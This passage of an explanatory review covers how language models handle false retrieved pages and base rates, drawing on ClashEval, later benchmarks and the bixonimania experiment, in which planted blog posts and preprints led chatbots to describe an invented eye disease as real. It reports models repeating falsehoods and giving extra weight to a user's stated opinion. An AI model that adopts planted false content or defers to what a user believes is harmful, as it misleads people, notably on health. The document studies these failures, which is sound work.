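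The results for comical names are harder to interpret. One question asked for a tennis player's doubles partner, Sandy Gumulya. The model named someone else without the page, but correctly answered Sandy Gumulya when the page had "Sandy Bubbleyumya". Similarly, it answered Kharkiv without the page, but Simferopol when the page had "Simpsonsopolis". Either the model worked out the real name from the joke, or the real name still appeared somewhere in the passage. Either way, the altered page helped the model by leaving clues that a competent forger would not.

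### An Olympic record at 200 metres per second

One example question in the paper is about the Olympic record in the men's 10,000 metres speed skating. The paper gives the correct answer as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of about 728 kilometres per hour. The actual record, which Nils van der Poel set in 2022, is 12 minutes 30.74 seconds.

The figure of 49.45 seconds probably comes from swimming. It is Caeleb Dressel's Olympic record in the 100 metres butterfly, and the researchers drew on record pages for swimming as well as speed skating. According to the paper, the model also answered 49.45 closed-book. A model asked about a 10,000-metre race would be very unlikely to give the same impossible time to the hundredth of a second, so the model probably received the swimming question and someone attached the wrong event when preparing the example. In that case the underlying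 test item may be sound.

A second fault in the row is that the altered times are multiples of 49.045 seconds instead of the reference time, 49.45 seconds. The paper describes them as 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 10 times the reference, and lists them as 4.904 seconds, 19.618 seconds, 1:13.567 and 8:10.450. A program may have read the ".45" as 45 thousandths of a second instead of 45 hundredths.

The model rejected only the shortest time, 4.904 seconds, and accepted the other three. If the question was about speed skating, all three are impossible, and 19.618 seconds would mean skating faster than sound. If it was about the 100 metres butterfly, 19.618 seconds is less than half the real record, and more than eight minutes is far too slow for an Olympic record. Either way, the model accepted at least two absurd times from the page, even though its own answer matched the reference.

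The researchers were studying implausible figures, but they also missed the 49.45 seconds, which remained in the paper as an example. ClashEval describes a quality check by GPT-4 for the drug and news questions, but only "filtering" for the sports ones. Anyone who compares the distance with the time will see the problem. The researchers had the knowledge and arithmetic needed to catch it, and models may also have what they need to catch many of the false pages they accept.

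### Using the model's confidence to choose

Wu and colleagues tried a simple remedy that needs no further training. Their token-probability correction keeps either the closed-book answer or the answer based on the page, depending on which has the higher average token probability.

This comparison favours the page. A model that copies a number from the text in front of it tends to be almost certain of each token, while the probabilities of closed-book answers are spread over the whole range. The calibrated version of the correction therefore compares percentiles. Suppose the closed-book answer has a probability of 0.80, which is higher than 70% of all closed-book answers, and the answer from the page has a probability of 0.95, which is higher than only 40% of all answers from pages. The raw comparison picks the page, and the calibrated one picks the closed-book answer. (These numbers are illustrative.)

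| Model and method | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, token probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, calibrated | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no correction | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, calibrated | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3, no correction | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3, calibrated | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

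The probabilities do contain useful information. When the researchers randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its closed-book ones, often enough to produce the same 8.5% prior bias, accuracy was only 57.5%. But confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, especially in weaker models. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers about people's names an average probability of 77%, but only 16.5% of them were correct. It also had the highest prior bias after calibration.

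The gains from calibration depend on the test's equal split between cases where the page is wrong and cases where the model is wrong. ClashEval deliberately contains far more errors than ordinary search results, and the researchers warn against treating its bias rates as real-world rates. By a rough calculation, calibration cut the rate at which GPT-4o followed a false page from 60.8% to 21.4%, but raised the rate at which it kept its own wrong answer from about 4.2% to 17.0%.

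Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pages are false. GPT-4o would know the right answer for about 23 of these, and the correction would stop it from giving up about 9 of those answers. Of the 950 true pages, GPT-4o's closed-book answer would be wrong for about 506, and the correction would make it keep about 65 more of those wrong answers. If ClashEval's rates carried over, about 27% of pages would have to be false before the correction did more good than harm. A designer could set a stricter threshold for overriding the page, but would then catch fewer false pages.

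Some other methods do the opposite. AdaCAD gives the page more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on false facts for which the model knew the right answer. The model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time without it, mostly because without AdaCAD it had often declined to answer.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often GPT-4 followed the retrieved text. The standard prompt told it to use the text to answer the question. A strict prompt told it not to rely on previous knowledge, and a loose one invited it to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the text much less often, and the drop was largest where it was most confident. With the strict prompt, it followed the text more often at every level of confidence. Because this measure only counts how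 often GPT-4 followed the text, it cannot show whether the loose prompt made it better at judging when to trust the text or just more reluctant to follow it.

### Coherent pages and mixed evidence

Earlier experiments had produced opposite results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and the models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models accepted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence, because after a name swap the rest of the passage still fits the original person, and a model can detect the mismatch.

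Most of ClashEval's false pages are true passages with one fact changed. Models may therefore reject some of them because the changed fact conflicts with the rest of the passage, not because it conflicts with background knowledge. An entirely invented page could be harder to catch than the benchmark suggests.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives each context a persuasion score, which measures how much the model's answer depends on that context. It also gives each person or thing a susceptibility score, which measures how easily a context can change the model's answers about it. Susceptibility is related to how familiar the model is likely to be with the subject.

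Xie and colleagues also found that models show confirmation bias when the evidence is mixed, favouring the part that agrees with their background knowledge. This may help to explain the results Wu and colleagues got when they put five documents in the prompt instead of one. GPT-4o followed the false answer 38% of the time with five documents, down from 58% with one. For Claude Opus, the rate fell only from 29% to 24%. Claude Opus also became less likely to adopt the retrieved answer when that answer was right and its own was wrong, doing so 78% of the time with five documents, down from 90% with one.

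Each ClashEval question asks for a single fact and does not require a model to combine several documents or reason through several steps. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a longer task would make a model more likely to notice a false figure or more likely to build on it.

### Newer models

Jeripity Venkata tested five later models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The false document was a single sentence, such as one saying that David Nutter directed a film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. The wrong name always came from the same category as the right one, so one director replaced another.

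| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Each figure is the share of questions on which the model repeated the false name. In the second column, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and a new message then told it that a source disagreed. Four of the five models now repeated the false name noticeably less often when the subject was famous. GPT-5.5, for instance, repeated it on 95% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71% of the best-known third.

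In the version most comparable to ClashEval, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then presented the false sentence. When the earlier answer had been correct, GPT-5.5 still switched 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 93% of the time, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o in ClashEval. A bare sentence from the user leaves nothing to cross-check, and a model may reasonably take it as a premise that the user wants it to adopt, so the higher rates do not prove that newer models are more gullible.

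The study did not vary the size of the error, but a few sentences were absurd by chance. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as a director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. Llama 4 Maverick rejected both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected only about four of the 450 sentences, so it rejected at most about four of the absurd ones.

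The instruction in the last column made the largest difference. It warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. With it, the three commercial models repeated the false name at most 12% of the time, so they evidently already had the ability to reject it. But every document in the experiment was false, so the result doesn't show how often the same instruction would make a model reject a true one.

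In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) show why that rate matters. They asked models to reply "unanswerable" when none of five retrieved documents contained the answer. On one set of questions, Google's Gemma correctly did so 52% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 only 3%. But Gemma also gave that reply to 28.6% of the questions that the documents did answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2. Much of Gemma's apparent skill was therefore a general tendency to say "unanswerable".

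Asking a model to write down what it knows before it answers may work better than telling it to distrust the context. Pham Van and Tran had models write notes on what they knew about each fact in the context, and marked whether each note confirmed or contradicted the fact. They tested this on questions where the context was false but the model knew the right answer. A recent Qwen model answered 8.2% of these questions correctly without notes and 67.0% with them. The smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B improved from 12.0% to 32.2%.

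They also ran their full system, which adds trained components to the notes, on 10,942 ClashEval records. With Llama, the system scored 11.1 points higher than Llama simply reading the page, but it still gave far more wrong answers than right ones. The system was also overconfident. Its average stated probability was 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. The published scores combine all sizes of error, so they don't show whether absurdity helps newer models reject false figures more than it helped GPT-4o.

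Fasolino tested how Llama 3.1 8B responds as more of its retrieved passages become false. A program altered places or numbers, or inserted a "not", in up to three passages, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Of the questions it had answered correctly with clean passages, the model failed 35.7% when one passage was false, 54.0% when two were, and 72.0% when all three were. In most of these failures, it did not repeat the falsehood. With three false passages, the model included the false detail in only 15.2% of all its answers and declined to commit in 62.9%. It had not always spotted the falsehood when it declined, since more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also described the evidence as insufficient.

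Even clean passages lowered the model's accuracy, from 83.7% closed-book to 77.6%. For example, it could name the team Colin Kaepernick had played for when asked closed-book, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search failed to find a relevant passage. The two conditions needed different instructions, so the comparison is not exact. The questions also concerned well-known subjects, and the gap would probably reverse for facts outside the model's training data.

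An earlier version of Fasolino's study contained an error that a plausibility check exposed. In the condition that was supposed to have no false passages, 14 answers changed from right to wrong and only one changed from wrong to right. A reviewer thought this was too lopsided to be random variation and asked for an explanation. Fasolino found that a formula in the program always altered at least one passage, even when the setting was zero. The model's answers had already contained evidence of the error, including one that placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany".

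## Do language models know base rates, and do they use them?

A rough idea of the right size is enough to reject a drug dose that is ten times too high, but many other claims are about how common something is, and judging them takes some knowledge of the base rate. If a page says that 60% of American 16-year-olds have used marijuana, a model needs to know roughly what the real share is and weigh it correctly against other evidence, including the page itself. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the other. A doctor may know that a disease is rare and still treat a positive test as near-proof of it, and a program can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong numbers.

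### What models know about the American population

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests only knowledge of base rates. Its 169 tasks draw on ten datasets about the United States, including the Census Bureau's yearly survey, government surveys of health and drug use, and the FBI's arrest statistics. Of these tasks, 75 cover how one characteristic varies with another, such as diabetes with age. The other 94 cover yes-or-no outcomes across combinations of two to five characteristics, such as depression by age, sex and income.

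One way to get a rate from a model is to ask about a single person, as in "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", and offer one letter for yes and another for no. The researchers use the probability the model gives to each letter just before it answers, not the answer itself. In their example, the model gives 0.01 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", with the rest going to other tokens, so its implied rate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Because an answer's position in the list can raise its probability, the researchers also swap the letters and average the results.

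Suppose the true share is 20%. The model is then wrong by 0.05 on "yes" and 0.05 on "no", a total error of 0.10. A guess of 50% would have an error of 0.60. The score is the percentage of this baseline error that the model avoids, here 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.60), or 83. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second baseline answers 0% for everyone if the outcome applies to no more than half of the population, and 100% otherwise. Its error here would be 0.40. The benchmark uses whichever baseline has the lower error, so the model's score drops to 75. A model that does no better than the baseline gets 0.

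With this method, the best models averaged only 22 out of 100 on the simpler tasks and 17 on the others. But the letter probabilities partly measure a model's confidence in its choice, rather than the base rate that a plausibility check needs. If one 16-year-old in five has used marijuana, the best answer about an unspecified 16-year-old is "no". A model that has learned the exact figure might put all its probability on "no", which the benchmark would treat as a rate of 0% and score as 0.

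Plečko and colleagues also asked for the probability directly. The model chose from 0%, 100% and the 20 five-point bands between them, and the researchers used the middle of the chosen band. The best averages rose to 41 and 33. This fits earlier evidence, cited in *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), that the probabilities models state in words are better calibrated than their token probabilities. Researchers could also ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this takes much more compute, and even 100 repeats can leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.

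The bands are too wide for rare events. If the true rate is 1%, the correct band is 0–5%, which counts as its midpoint, 2.5%, an error of 1.5 points. Answering 0% is wrong by only one point, so the correct band scores 0. The same happens for any true rate below 1.25%. The scores therefore cannot show whether a model can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, which someone checking a claim about a rare side effect would want to know.

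OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which the researchers tested on 63 of the harder tasks, did better than the openly available models. But a simple rule that gives every group the true national rate did about as well or better, with a score of 46. Under this rule, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old get the same probability of diabetes. If the researchers had used it as the zero point, every model would have scored close to 0. The rule does have an advantage, because it uses the exact national rate. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models were wrong about the overall level or about the differences between groups.

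GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 of the hardest tasks, and web search did not raise any of those scores. The models did best on arrests, census questions, university degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact tables for three of these four subjects, although the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions.

They also tested whether a model can learn rates from text about individuals. They sampled people from the drug survey, had another model write 2,500 short life stories, such as one about a 22-year-old bookshop worker who had never tried marijuana, and trained two small models on the stories. When asked directly for percentages, Llama 3 8B improved on 6 of the 10 simpler drug-survey tasks and Mistral 7B on 3, but neither improved on any of the 33 harder ones. The stories contained the right proportions, but the models did not reliably learn them. Ordinary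 web text is an even worse source of base rates, because people write more about unusual cases than about typical ones.

### Estimates worth about five observations

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models directly for averages and proportions. The models answered with probability distributions, which give both a best estimate and a range. The 178 questions come from a US health survey, a database of company finances and a set of job advertisements with salaries. Many are about groups defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions. An example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Probably nobody has published that number, so a model has to estimate it from related knowledge.

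The researchers compared these estimates with estimates from a few real observations, such as the average weight of five randomly chosen patients from the same group. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the sample-based one.

| Subject | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
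| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

By this measure, the model's background knowledge was worth between 10 and 20 observations in health and fewer than five for salaries. The finance figures hardly change with sample size, probably because a few very large companies dominate the averages, so even a sample of 30 companies gives a poor estimate. The models did less well on average error than on these win rates, because a model that is usually closer can still occasionally be far off. Overall, Renda and colleagues judged the models' estimates to be worth about five observations.

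The stated ranges matter as much as the estimates, because a checker has to decide how far a figure can be from the estimate before flagging it. In company finance, even the best models needed a range of three standard deviations either side of their estimate to include 80% of the true values. With a well-calibrated bell curve, two standard deviations would include 95%. A checker that flagged every figure more than two standard deviations away would therefore wrongly flag more than 20% of true figures, rather than 5%. The models also tended to guess too high in all three subjects. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

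The researchers excluded the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it misread the units, which made its errors orders of magnitude larger than the others'. A model that confuses dollars with millions of dollars cannot do even a coarse check. The newest models in both benchmarks date from spring 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 know.

### Ignoring the base rate

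A factory has two machines. Machine A makes 60% of the items, and 5% of its output is defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 3% of its output is defective. If an item is defective, how likely is it that machine A made it?

*DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with questions written around their mistakes, gives an example of base-rate neglect. Out of 1,000 items, machine A makes 600, of which 30 are defective, and machine B makes 400, of which 12 are defective. Machine A made 30 of the 42 defective items, so the probability that a defective item came from machine A is 5/7, or about 71%. A model answered 5/8 because it compared the defect rates, 5% and 3%, without accounting for how many items each machine makes. It then checked its work by confirming that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but this could not reveal the error because any pair of complementary probabilities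 adds up to 1.

The error is easy to miss here because the machines make similar numbers of items. Chen and colleagues' follow-up question reduces machine A's share to 1%. Out of 10,000 items, machine A makes 100, 5 of them defective, and machine B makes 9,900, 297 of them defective. The right answer falls to 5/302, or about 1.7%, but the shortcut still gives 62.5%.

Screening web pages for fabrications is more like the second question. In the earlier screening example, only 2% of the claims were fabricated, and about 25% of the flags were right. A model that ignored the 2% base rate and used only the detection rate (80%) and the false-alarm rate (5%) would be far too confident in its flags. It would calculate that 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%, of them were right.

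Chen and colleagues give one example of the error but don't report how often it occurred, and the models they trained were small. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and language models do better when a problem gives counts, such as 30 of 42, instead of percentages. A leading model can surely do the factory sum today. Checking a page is harder because nobody supplies the percentages or points out that the question calls for a base rate.

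### A doctor, a nurse and an operation

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had models supply the percentages themselves. They adapted a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model first estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that the man, or in other sessions the woman, recently performed surgery, and it estimates that chance again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Applying Bayes' rule to the first estimate and these percentages gives what the second estimate should have been.

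The researchers ran 420 sessions with each of two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the answers with those of 294 people from the original experiment. The last two columns show the average probability that the person who operated is the doctor, first as respondents stated it and then as their own percentages imply it.

| Respondent | Man is the doctor, before the news | Said no nurses operate | Man operated: stated / implied | Woman operated: stated / implied |
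| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 69–70% | 35% | 86% / 88% | 78% / 72% |
| GPT-4o | 72–73% | 99% | 96% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64–65% | 100% | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

The models' stated answers fell one to five points short of their own percentages. Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models can update in a broadly Bayesian way, but that they do so by applying a rigid rule, whereas people give graded estimates.

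However, this is a weak test of whether the models use base rates. If no nurse ever operates, anyone who operates must be the doctor, so the base rate doesn't affect the answer. It would be 100% even if only one doctor in a thousand were a woman. If doctors were instead 20 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, then with GPT-4o's starting estimate of 73%, the right answers would be about 98% for the man and 88% for the woman. A gap like that would show that the models were using the base rate. People's answers had a gap of eight points, and the models' answers had almost none.

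An estimate of exactly 0% is also risky in a plausibility check. If a model gives a zero probability to a nurse having performed an operation, and updates consistently, no evidence can raise that estimate, because multiplying by zero gives zero. The model would therefore flag a true report of such an operation as false.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions where it had first given its percentages for doctors and nurses, but its median answer was 95% when it gave them last. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people showed a smaller one. Models seem more likely to use the relevant rates when they have already written them down. Similarly, Pham Van and Tran found that models resisted false documents much better after writing notes on what they knew.

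The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another part of the study. The models estimated probabilities for a pilot and a flight attendant, then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. A third person said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The median rating of this statement, on a scale from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, was 1 from Claude, 2 from GPT-4o and 3 or 4 from people. Vitali and Banaji argue that the models condemned someone for the same kind of reasoning they had just used.

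That may be unfair to the models. In the other experiment, nearly all their answers implied that nurses never operate. If so, both people are certainly doctors, so they are equally likely to be doctors and the third person is wrong. This would justify a low rating for accuracy, though not necessarily for fairness. Models trained to avoid stereotypes might also hide true differences between groups when they check a statistic. To test this, Plečko and colleagues compared results on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race with results on the 51 that do not. Most models did slightly worse on the tasks that mention sex or race.

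### Updating on someone's opinion

Atwell and colleagues used questions with less certain answers than who performs surgery, such as how an unfinished negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome before and after a piece of evidence, and for the probability of that evidence with and without the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's starting probability is 30%, and it rates the evidence 80% likely with the outcome and 20% likely without it. Its second answer should then be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. An answer of 80% would be too large a change, and 40% too small. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer because it compares the model's estimates with each other.

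The researchers then added an opinion to the prompt, either the user's or an unnamed third party's. Because an opinion can be legitimate evidence, the third party's served as a control for how much one should count. The models gave more weight to the user's opinion than to the third party's, which significantly increased the error in most of the models that already moved too far. A model may therefore judge a fabricated claim more leniently when the user seems to believe it than when the user merely asks about a page that contains it.

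Atwell and colleagues also cite Qiu and colleagues, who found that language models departed further from Bayes' rule than people did. The models looked better in the surgery experiment, probably because its evidence was nearly conclusive and left little to weigh.

A designer can avoid some of these errors by having a program do the updating. In OpenEstimate, the models supplied only their initial estimates, and Renda and colleagues used a formula to combine these with real observations. With five observations, the combined estimate beat the observations alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects, even salaries, where o4-mini's own estimates were poor. A checking system could similarly take a plausible range from the model and do the remaining calculations itself.

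### When believable conclusions excuse bad arguments

Base-rate neglect means giving background knowledge too little weight. Models also make the opposite error and let background knowledge influence questions where it is irrelevant. One such question is whether an argument is logically valid, which means that its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid despite its absurd conclusion. An argument can also be invalid and have a true conclusion, as in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines."

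*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten Qwen and Gemma models on arguments like these. The 1,280 examples cover all 64 standard combinations of premises, and half have a true conclusion. The models judged each argument either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table presents the task as a check for faulty arguments.

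| Model and method | True conclusion: faulty arguments caught | True conclusion: valid ones rejected | False conclusion: faulty arguments caught | False conclusion: valid ones rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | 68% | 0% | 98% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 87% | 1% | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 91% | 3% | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 99% | 5% | 100% | 8% |

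When they answered immediately, both models rejected 39% of the valid arguments that had a false conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B also missed about a third of the faulty arguments that had a true conclusion. Reasoning step by step removed most of the difference.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" the same way, using single statements.

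The two directions were similar, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models above on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction scored only between −0.17 and 0.13 when compared with directions for two unrelated judgements. The bias tended to be stronger for models and prompts where the two directions were more similar.

This correlation could have another explanation, so the researchers changed the models' activations to test it. Adding or subtracting the true–false direction in some later layers reversed many of a model's judgements about validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed judgements about truth. They also calculated the average difference between activations in the two tasks and added a multiple of it while Qwen2.5-32B was judging arguments. The average gap in accuracy between arguments where plausibility helped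 and those where it misled fell from 35 points to 7, and overall accuracy stayed at about 82%.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but did not make the directions significantly less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the directions are similar because most valid arguments in the training data also have true premises, but they have not tested this.

The overlap matters when a model checks a page for internal consistency, because that is also a question of logic. A mean of 3.47 from 20 whole-number answers looks ordinary, and only arithmetic shows that it is impossible. If models treat tables as they treat these arguments, they will be too lenient with a fabricated study that reports an expected result and too harsh on a sound study that reports a surprising one. The experiment did not include tables or statistics, so this is a guess. A sensible precaution is to ask about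 consistency and plausibility separately, have the model write out its reasoning about consistency, and leave the arithmetic to a program.

### How large an error has to be

Suppose a page gives the average weight of a group of patients. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five patients has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 kg. Assume the model's estimate is about as accurate as that five-patient average, in line with the OpenEstimate results, and that its errors follow a bell curve.

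A check that flags any figure more than 18 kg from the model's estimate would wrongly flag about 4% of genuine figures. It would catch almost every figure that someone had doubled, but only about 11% of figures that were 7 kg too high. Lowering the limit to 7 kg would catch 56% of the figures that were 7 kg too high, but also flag 43% of genuine figures. The model's knowledge is too imprecise for a small alteration to stand out. ClashEval found the same pattern in practice, with models more likely to reject a false figure the further it was from their own answer.

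Rates within small groups are harder still. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29 who asks how likely she is to have diabetes. Suppose the true figure is 10%. A score of 33, the best average on the harder tasks, would correspond to an error of about 7 percentage points, since always answering 0% would be wrong by 10. A model with that error could safely reject a page that gave a figure of 70%. It could not distinguish 10% from 16%, though the difference might well affect whether she gets tested.

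## The invented disease bixonimania and other made-up medical details

Knowing roughly what a figure should be does not help a model recognize an invented disease. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a skin condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. Several chatbots soon described it as real.

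### From a blog post to a medical journal

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman on the Scientific American podcast *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model's answers. She invented a university and a researcher to make the claim look credible, and posted a few mentions of the disease on blogs. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers put online without peer review.

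The first post appeared in March 2024. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 26 April under the invented author names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a program that recognises the disease in photographs of eyelids. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May and describes a randomised trial of a blue lamp.

By then, chatbots were repeating the claim. In April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. The search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*.

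Some of Osmanovic Thunström's questions named the disease, while others described only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When she didn't name it, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. That order would make sense for a rare disease, but the chatbots were still treating bixonimania as real.

Some doctors repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes and published their results in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus in November 2024. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a source for it. The claim fit their data on screen time, which averaged 3.1 hours for patients with mild dark circles and 6.6 hours for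 those with severe ones. It fit less well with the patients' skin color, which was brown, brownish black or bluish grey rather than the pink hue described in the preprints.

The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* published its report on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second paper. The notice that replaced it, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Withdrawn*, gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the first paper.

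### The clues and the checks that would catch them

Osmanovic Thunström planted many signs that the papers were fake. The table groups the main ones, and some faults that may have been accidental, by the kind of check that would find them.

| Clue | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The statement "this entire paper is made up"; "fifty made-up individuals"; a reference labelled as fictional | Reading the whole document |
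| A name ending in "-mania", a psychiatric term, for an eyelid condition | Background knowledge |
| Thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy; money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation | Background knowledge |
| "Blue" light with a wavelength of 500–700 nm; skin types Q to Z | Background knowledge |
| A university spelled both "Asteria" and "Austeria"; 50 participants in the abstract but 100 in the table | Internal consistency |
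| A university and a city that do not exist; a lead author with no other record | Corroboration |

Blue light has a wavelength of roughly 450 to 495 nm, but the range in the preprints runs from green to red. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by its reaction to the sun, has six types, numbered I to VI.

Osmanovic Thunström chose the suffix "-mania" so that any doctor would see that the disease was invented, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because real medical names are often misleading. A pyogenic granuloma, a common harmless growth on the skin, neither produces pus nor is a true granuloma. A check that rejected every disease with a misleading name would also reject pyogenic granuloma.

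The plainest clue, an admission that the paper is made up, is easy to miss. It comes in the results section of the first preprint, directly after the claim that the program was 92% accurate. Neither preprint's abstract contains such an admission. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 appears in the first preprint only in the abstract. If the search passed on only that passage, Perplexity's model could not have read the admission, though it could still have noticed the wavelength and the odd name.

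### What the numbers would have shown

The forensic checks on trial data work well on these papers. The first preprint reports that the program recognised 94% of diseased eyelids and 90% of healthy ones, and was 92% accurate overall. Overall accuracy is the average of the other two figures, weighted by the share of each kind of image, so about half of the images must have shown the disease. The abstract mentions "millions of images", and two million images would include about a million of diseased eyelids. But if one person in 90,000 has bixonimania, there are only about 89,000 patients among the world's eight billion people, and each would have had to supply about 11 photographs.

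The second preprint fails John Carlisle's test for randomised trials, which looks for differences between the groups before treatment begins. The group about to receive the blue lamp rated the pinkness around their eyes at an average of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 (standard deviation 2), while the control group averaged 4 (standard deviation 3). With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/50 + 3²/50), or about 0.51. The 3-point gap is almost six times the standard error, and random assignment would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million trials.

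The lamp group's ratings then rose by an average of 3 points. If these figures are correct, the final average was 10, the top of the scale, so every participant must have finished at the maximum. The trial was also supposed to exclude anyone who already had a pigmentation problem around the eyes, which is hard to reconcile with a starting average of 7.

A language model could find all of these numerical errors with a calculator and a little knowledge of statistics. They would be good evidence that the studies were unreliable, but weaker evidence that the disease was invented. Numerical errors are common in honest papers, so a reader who found these might conclude that bixonimania was a real condition with a badly run trial.

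### Did the claim come through search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data. She told Feltman that developers build language models on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that goes back to 2007, and that she expected the disease to reach the models that way. But she added that chatbots now also take in live information from the internet.

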